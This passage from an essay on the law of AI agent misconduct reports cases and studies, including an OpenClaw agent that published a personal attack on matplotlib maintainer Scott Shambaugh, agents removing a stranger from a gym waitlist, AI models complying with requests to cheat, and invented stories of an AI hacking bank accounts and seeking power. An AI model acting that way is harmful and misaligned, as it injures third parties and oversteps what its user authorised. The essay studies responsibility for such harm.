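With *p* at 1 percent, this comes to about 5 percent, so 300 clean runs show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the rate is below about 1 percent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so it would take about 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. In the invented example, the user was 7 percent likely to have wanted the harm if the rate was 1 percent, and 89 percent likely if it was one in 10,000. Three hundred clean runs are too few to show which of those figures is closer to the truth.

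Investigators can also change one thing at a time between runs. If deleting "whatever it takes" from a prompt cuts the rate of removals from 20 percent to 1 percent, the phrase made a big difference, but that doesn't show that the user expected it to.

All this assumes that the investigator can recreate the original conditions, but developers retire old models and websites change. If the gym's software provider has fixed the flaw that Bird reported, every rerun on the live site will be clean, regardless of what happened in April. Aikido avoided that problem by building a mock site, but its prompts weren't Bird's. Ten runs are also very few. Even if all ten had been clean, the true rate could have been as high as 26 percent.

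An agent's memory is harder to rebuild than a website. OpenClaw agents add to their own notes as they work, and Gruber and Hilgert found that the program doesn't keep the full text the model received at each step. Even when they held fixed everything they could control, they couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically every time. When they asked for a reminder, for example, it might create a scheduled task or edit a file of regular checks.

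Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose its top-scoring token, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), results still varied across ten runs of each agent at that setting, and for one agent they varied more than at a higher temperature. A carefully controlled test can reduce the variation. *ContractBench* (2026) used fixed model versions and a simulated clock, and 86.6 percent of 733 combinations of model and task gave the same result on every run. Most of the rest involved a few tasks where timing mattered.

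### Vague on purpose

Some users may keep an instruction vague because they want something they would rather not ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing 597 people in the United States ten die rolls and paying them one cent for every point they reported. Someone who saw a two and reported a six gained four cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report them, and they instructed it in one of three ways. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the program, and the results were very similar.

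| Who reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

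Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows two, report six" has to state the lie explicitly, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the lie to the program, which gives them what Köbis and colleagues call plausible deniability. The 15 percent figure is based on a slightly strict measure of honesty, because only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

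People usually instruct AI agents in words, and the effect was much weaker with instructions of that kind. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for another person and for an AI model. By their own account, they asked for honest reports in about 75 percent of the instructions, the same share as with explicit rules. They didn't ask for clearly more cheating from the AI than from the person. So the study doesn't show that people who type short prompts usually hope for something dishonest.

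The study shows how hard it is to infer intent from wording. The people who wrote the instructions classed 25 percent of them as requests to cheat, while independent readers classed 40 percent that way. Most of the gap came from requests for partial cheating, which readers saw in 25 percent of the instructions and writers in 10 percent. The writers may have been hiding something, or the readers may have been too suspicious, and a jury reading a defendant's prompts would face the same uncertainty.

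Some hints are easy to read. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", followed by a smiley. Taken literally, the prompt leaves the choice to the AI, but the only way to earn more was to lie.

The AI models carried out most requests for full cheating, while people often refused them. When told to be honest, both overwhelmingly reported the rolls honestly. In this experiment, therefore, a dishonest report was good evidence of a dishonest request. This inference is less reliable for an agent trying to get into a full class, because the obstacle may lead it to break rules without anyone's encouragement.

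A short prompt is weak evidence of bad intent, because it can nearly always be explained by the user not wanting to type more. That explanation doesn't apply to the participants with the dial, who didn't have to type their instructions. Vagueness becomes suspicious when it is selective. Suppose a manager gives an agent exact instructions about the length, layout and deadline of a report on a rival firm, then adds, "get their unpublished sales figures, I don't need to know how." He has been precise about everything except the part that might be illegal. It is also suspicious if a user replies "just sort it out" after the agent warns that it would have to break into something.

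Comparing a prompt with the user's other prompts helps in judging what he intended. A five-word prompt is stronger evidence of intent when it is unusually short for him, as it would be if he normally writes a page, than when he always writes five words. Even then, he may have accepted that the agent might use a harmful method without wanting it to. If he kept the instruction vague to avoid finding out what the agent was doing, a court may treat him as wilfully blind.

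### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer in Yao's example of a "computational frolic", works on matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, according to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, which responded with a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh.

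At first nobody knew who was running the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reconstructed its activity from public records on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack on him eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but someone could still have sent the agent a message during that time.

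The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator described sending mostly very short messages, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent described the criticism it was getting, the operator reported replying only "you should act more professional".

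The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the sentence comes between two denials. Read literally, though, it is close to a confession, which is a good reason not to base a case on one hastily typed line.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down." It also had a rule not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by the line "Everything else is fair game." The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. Plenty of harmless people might write something similar for fun, so the file is weak evidence that the operator wanted an attack. It is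 better evidence of carelessness, since the operator let an agent with a combative personality publish without review.

The operator may not have written the combative lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh noticed that some lines had human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like AI writing. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw transcripts record the changes an agent makes to files with its editing tools, but not changes a person makes directly. If the transcripts were complete and contained no edit adding "Don't stand down", the line probably came from the operator.

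Shambaugh personally estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which supports the first explanation because it doesn't fit an operator who was out to cause trouble. But the operator could have invented the whole account, and did leave the agent running for six days after the attack. That suggests indifference to the harm, though it doesn't show that the operator had wanted the harm beforehand.

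The agent's account was little help. It wrote that its operator's instruction to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the attack, but it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice.

The operator was careless or perhaps reckless if the agent acted alone, but the attack was intentional if the operator ordered it. This difference matters a great deal for judging the operator. Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters less than people assume, because personal attacks are now easy to make and hard to trace either way, and that is true for the next victim. The transcripts could probably show whether the operator ordered the attack, but the operator didn't publish them. Under Yao's rule, a court could hold that against the operator, which seems fair if the operator still had them and chose to release only the personality file and a few quotations.

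## How people judge a user whose agent went too far

If a dispute over an AI agent goes to a jury, ordinary people will decide what the user foresaw and sometimes what the user intended. Psychologists usually study judgements like these by giving people short invented stories and asking for ratings.

### Henry Brown asks for money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) contains the stories closest to the gym case. In its first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options and decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

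The participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80.4 and Henry 42.2 for causing the losses, 78.4 and 45 for blame, and 67.9 and 38.1 for how far each could have foreseen the outcome.

Participants disagreed widely about how much Henry was to blame. Their ratings averaged 45, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) of 34.9 points. If they had spread their answers evenly across the whole scale, the standard deviation would have been 100/√12, or about 28.9, so many of them must have put Henry near one end or the other.

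The second experiment compared three versions of the story, with a little over 50 people reading each. In the version where Henry told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, the ranking reversed, with Henry scoring 82 for cause and the AI 62.2. The gap in blame was wider, at 86.7 to 47.4. This version also calls Henry "a malicious user", so the label may account for some of the change.

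In another version Henry again asked only for money, and the results were much the same as in the first experiment. In the last version he asked for nothing and just told the AI that he needed funds for a political campaign. The AI began seeking power for itself and hacked the bank. His average blame was 49.4, compared with 49.7 when he had asked for money. Oddly, asking added almost nothing to his blame. People may give a middling score to any human involved, in which case the score is weak evidence of what they think he intended.

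### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado then had the AI give the instruction and Henry carry it out. When the AI said only "generate money quickly" and Henry decided to hack the bank, people rated Henry's blame at 93.9 and the AI's at 25.9. When Henry had made the same vague request, his blame score was about twice the AI's 25.9.

This looks like a stricter standard for humans, but the swap also changed who received the request. The AI's request went to a person who could have refused, which alone might reduce the blame on whoever made it. A version with two humans would help separate these explanations.

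When the instruction named the crime, people blamed the human more than the AI, whichever of them gave the order. Henry's blame score was about 87 both when he ordered the hack and when he carried it out on the AI's orders. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung, Mengxuan Helen Qiao and Lagnado, with humans in both roles, people generally treated the person who carried out the harmful act as its cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following explicit orders as having little autonomy, so they hold the person who gave the orders responsible. Criminal law similarly holds a person responsible for a crime they commit through an innocent agent.

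### Adding a developer, or just more detail

The last two experiments added details to the story. In one, the developer had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the problem. In the same experiment, Henry went grocery shopping after asking for money, although the developer expected users to supervise the AI continuously. In the other, the story included an explanation that an AI agent has two parts, a language model that plans the steps and a tool that carries them out. The table gives the average blame in each version, including one in which the developer knew about the danger and released the AI anyway.

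| What the story says | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| Henry asks only for money | 50 | 74 | – |
| Henry asks for nothing | 49 | 73 | – |
| Henry orders the hack; the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Henry asks only for money, then goes shopping; the developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Henry asks only for money; the AI has two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

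Henry's blame fell from 50 to 36 when the story added a careless developer, even though Henry was also at fault in that version for leaving the AI alone. Leaving it alone may have raised his blame, but if so, the developer's failure lowered it by more.

The bottom row is more troubling because explaining how the AI worked cut Henry's blame almost in half, even though he had done exactly what he did in the second row and the AI was the same kind of system. Participants rated each party on a separate scale and could have given everybody 100, so the scoring didn't require his blame to fall. A defence lawyer could apparently help a client just by calling an engineer to describe the parts of an agent. The explanation made no such difference when Henry had ordered the hack.

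These comparisons are between separate groups of people, and the later groups were about eight years older on average, so the exact differences are uncertain. The drop from 50 to 36 was barely statistically significant, but the drop to 28 was clearly significant.

Carro and Lagnado never asked participants whether Henry intended the hack, so intent came up only when participants explained their ratings in their own words. In the first experiment, 26 percent of the explanations referred to intent or foreseeability.

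### The chairman who didn't care

Most experiments on judgments of intent follow one that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a plan will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the harm and only wants the profit, and he approves the plan. Other people heard the same story, except that the plan would help the environment.

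Most of those who heard about the harm (82 percent) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who heard about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories. Philosophers call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

Knobe's sample was just 78 people. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found the same effect, with 90.5 percent calling the harm intentional and only 7.5 percent calling the help intentional. The size of the effect varied with people's gender, migration background and whether they were managers, but not with their personality traits.

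Philosophers still disagree about how to explain this. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how people use the word "intentionally". Others think people infer further attitudes from the chairman's words, or that blaming him leads them to misapply the word. McGuire (2014) argues that the effect may arise only because the stories are hypothetical. If so, it would be a poor guide to real trials.

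The chairman knew about the harm before he approved the plan. A user would be in the same position if their agent wrote, "I can get you in by removing the person ahead," and they replied, "I don't care about them, just get me in." Most people would probably say that this user removed the person intentionally, and the removal would often count as intentional in law too. Andrew Bird says he received no such message before the cancellation, so we can infer little from the Knobe effect about how people would judge him.

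If jurors call a result intentional partly because it is bad, this matters more for a user who saw harm as merely possible. Jurors may find intent where the user only took a risk, which would erase the difference between recklessness and the higher levels of fault. The chairman story can't test this because it presents the harm as certain.

### Testing the effect on machines

*You Did That on Purpose!*, a 2024 conference paper, tested the Knobe effect with a human, a humanoid robot and an android (a robot made to look like a real person). The effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot. An agent that sends WhatsApp messages has no body, but its messages can sound quite human, so it is hard to guess which of the three it most resembles.

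Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared how people judged a robot, a human and a group that each made a decision affecting the environment. When the story said the robot knew what would happen, people agreed that it knew, much as they did for the human. But they blamed the robot less when its decision caused harm than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may be wary of letting the responsible human escape blame when someone has been hurt.

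Participants in these experiments judged what the machine knew or intended, but not what a person who had given it an instruction intended, which a court would need to know about a user.

Language models can also show the Knobe effect when they judge intent. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little sign of it in models that had only been pretrained, but all the fine-tuned versions rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. A model used to infer a user's intent from an agent's logs is likely to have the same bias.

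### Robots, cars and the option to take over

Research on blaming machines is older than AI agents. In 2006 Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that when a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and other participants less. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan reported a similar pattern in 2021 with stories about human-robot teams that failed at a task. People blamed a robot without autonomy hardly more than the surroundings, but they blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human.

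*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a person and a machine shared the driving and killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had, people blamed the human more, by about 3 to 17 points in five studies. For the same mistake, a machine that did the main driving received a blame score of 57.2 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine.

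*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that 198 people blamed machine drivers *more* than human drivers for the same mistakes. Both findings can be right, because the stories in this study had only one driver. People may judge a machine harshly when it is on its own and more gently when they can also blame a human, who in an agent's case will usually be the user who set the task.

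Observers may blame a user just for having had the option to step in. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that observers blamed people more for an AI's mistake if those people could have switched to manual control. According to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, the option also reduced the blame on the manufacturer and the AI. One proposed explanation is that observers can easily imagine the human acting differently.

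Most agents have something like a manual mode, since the user can require approval before certain steps or do the job by hand. People who know that OpenClaw users can limit what their agents do could judge Bird more harshly for this reason. It also gives companies a reason to offer an approval setting that they expect nearly everyone to switch off.

More recent work supports the idea that people first look for whoever broke a rule. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, who judged descriptions of humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. Blaming one also reduced the blame on the other.

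*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result when the story didn't reveal whose mistake it was. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, unfairly rejected loan applicants. They gave a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other team member was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when participants imagined being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing the AI as less autonomous. They didn't register their study plans in advance.

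### What users feel they did

A user's own feeling of responsibility can differ from outsiders' judgement. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. As the level of automation rose, people felt less in control of the result. They also judged the gap between pressing a button and seeing its effect to be longer, which psychologists take as a sign of a weaker sense of control.

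People can feel less in control without feeling less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people decide jointly with either another person or a machine how to divide money, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt.

A user who says "It didn't feel like something I did" may well be sincere, but the statement is poor evidence about intent, because automation can weaken the feeling of having done something even in someone who wanted the result. For example, a user who set an agent to remove a rival and then went to bed might feel quite detached from the removal the next morning.

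### Credit for success, blame for failure

Participants in *Intelligence brings responsibility* judged a driver who was advised by an AI assistant. They held the assistant more responsible when things went well than when they went badly, though they still called it a tool. Louis Longin, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that people may relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it.

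For users, the asymmetry may be reversed. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who write with a language model deserve less credit for good results, because they put in less effort and skill, but can still deserve full blame for harmful ones.

Brian Earp and colleagues tested part of this in 2024 with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. People generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had learned from the user's own earlier writing. Personalising the model mostly made no difference to how much people blamed users for harmful texts.

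If people blamed users for expressing themselves through the model, personalisation should have increased the blame as well, because it makes the output more the user's own. It didn't, perhaps because people blame users for failing to check the output, whether or not the model is personalised. That is closer to a judgement of negligence than of intent, so people may blame an agent's user heavily without believing that the user meant any harm.

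### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the stories reveal. Carro and Lagnado told readers that the AI "took the initiative" and chose the crime "autonomously", so it isn't surprising that people blamed the AI more than Henry. Nyilasy and colleagues left the source of the mistake open, and people leaned towards blaming the human. In real disputes, the source is usually unclear at first, but it may become clear if the logs are good enough. For Bird's waitlist request, even the order of events is disputed.

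The stories also differ in how they present the AI. Joo (2024) found in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), explaining how an AI worked reduced the blame on it. Kim and Hinds had found that a robot's explanations reduced the blame on other participants but not on the robot, and in Carro and Lagnado's work the description of the agent's parts mainly helped Henry. Explanations clearly affect blame, but nobody can yet predict who will be blamed less because of them.

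The studies also measured different things. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked about responsibility, which can mean blame, causal responsibility or a duty to put things right. Someone might reasonably think that Henry's request was a necessary cause of the hack, that he was slightly to blame for being so vague, and that he didn't intend the hack at all. A single "responsibility" score wouldn't separate these three judgments.

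How much people blame the user also depends on who else they can blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants discussed who was responsible when chatbots manipulated people. For a chatbot that hid its reasoning, 13 named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. But the user was the victim in that study, so people are unlikely to divide responsibility the same way when a stranger loses a place in a queue.

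An experiment better suited to this subject would use a story like Bird's and vary the wording of the request and what the user already knew about the agent. It would show readers the messages without telling them who made the decision. It would ask separately whether the user caused the loss, intended it, foresaw it and deserved blame. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Should the law follow these judgements?

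The best reason to follow people's judgements is that the law already relies on them. Carro and Lagnado point out that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, a view they trace to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Juries also use common sense when they decide what a reasonable person would have foreseen. People also need to know roughly what they might be liable for when they use an agent, and few will read a statute first. A rule that most people found absurd would be hard to obey and would probably lose their respect.

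Some of these judgements are sensible. People blamed Henry far more for ordering a bank robbery than for asking for money, and most legal systems would do the same.

But people can also be unfair to users. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 study, found that people mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that the driver had become less able to prevent the crash. The researchers had expected people to blame drivers less when drivers were less able to intervene. A user who is asleep while an agent works could be blamed unfairly in the same way.

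People may also punish bad luck. Merz and Terrucha's *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* used a game in which chance can turn a fair choice into an unfair result, or the reverse. Typing a prompt is a bit like playing this game, because the same prompt can lead to different results. In the preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on the outcome, and a human player's intentions made only a marginal difference. A court that followed this pattern would treat two users who typed the same prompt for the same reason very differently if one agent happened to cancel a reservation and the other didn't. The law already does this to some extent, as when it punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, but without treating the luckier person as having intended less.

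Awad and colleagues worried that if juries blame a machine less whenever a human also made a mistake, manufacturers will have less reason to make the machine safer. They suggested that federal rules might be needed instead of standards set by juries. If juries blame users for not supervising their agents, developers could likewise have less reason to make agents safer, though the Henry Brown experiments suggest that people do blame a developer who has plainly been careless.

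*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the legal theorists Andreas von Hirsch and Andrew Simester, who argue that the state "should get it right" when it labels someone a culpable wrongdoer, because people who have done no wrong are entitled not to be labelled that way. On this view, convicting a user of intending a harm is unjust if the user didn't intend it, even if nine in ten people would say the user did.

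These objections are strongest when a court must decide what a particular user had in mind. Ordinary judgement is a much better guide to what an instruction meant, because that depends on how ordinary people understand it. If the court asked a hundred people whether "get me in, whatever it takes" allows an agent to remove a stranger, and ninety-five said no, that would be good evidence that the words didn't authorise the removal, but it wouldn't show whether Leo, the invented gym member who typed them, hoped for that.
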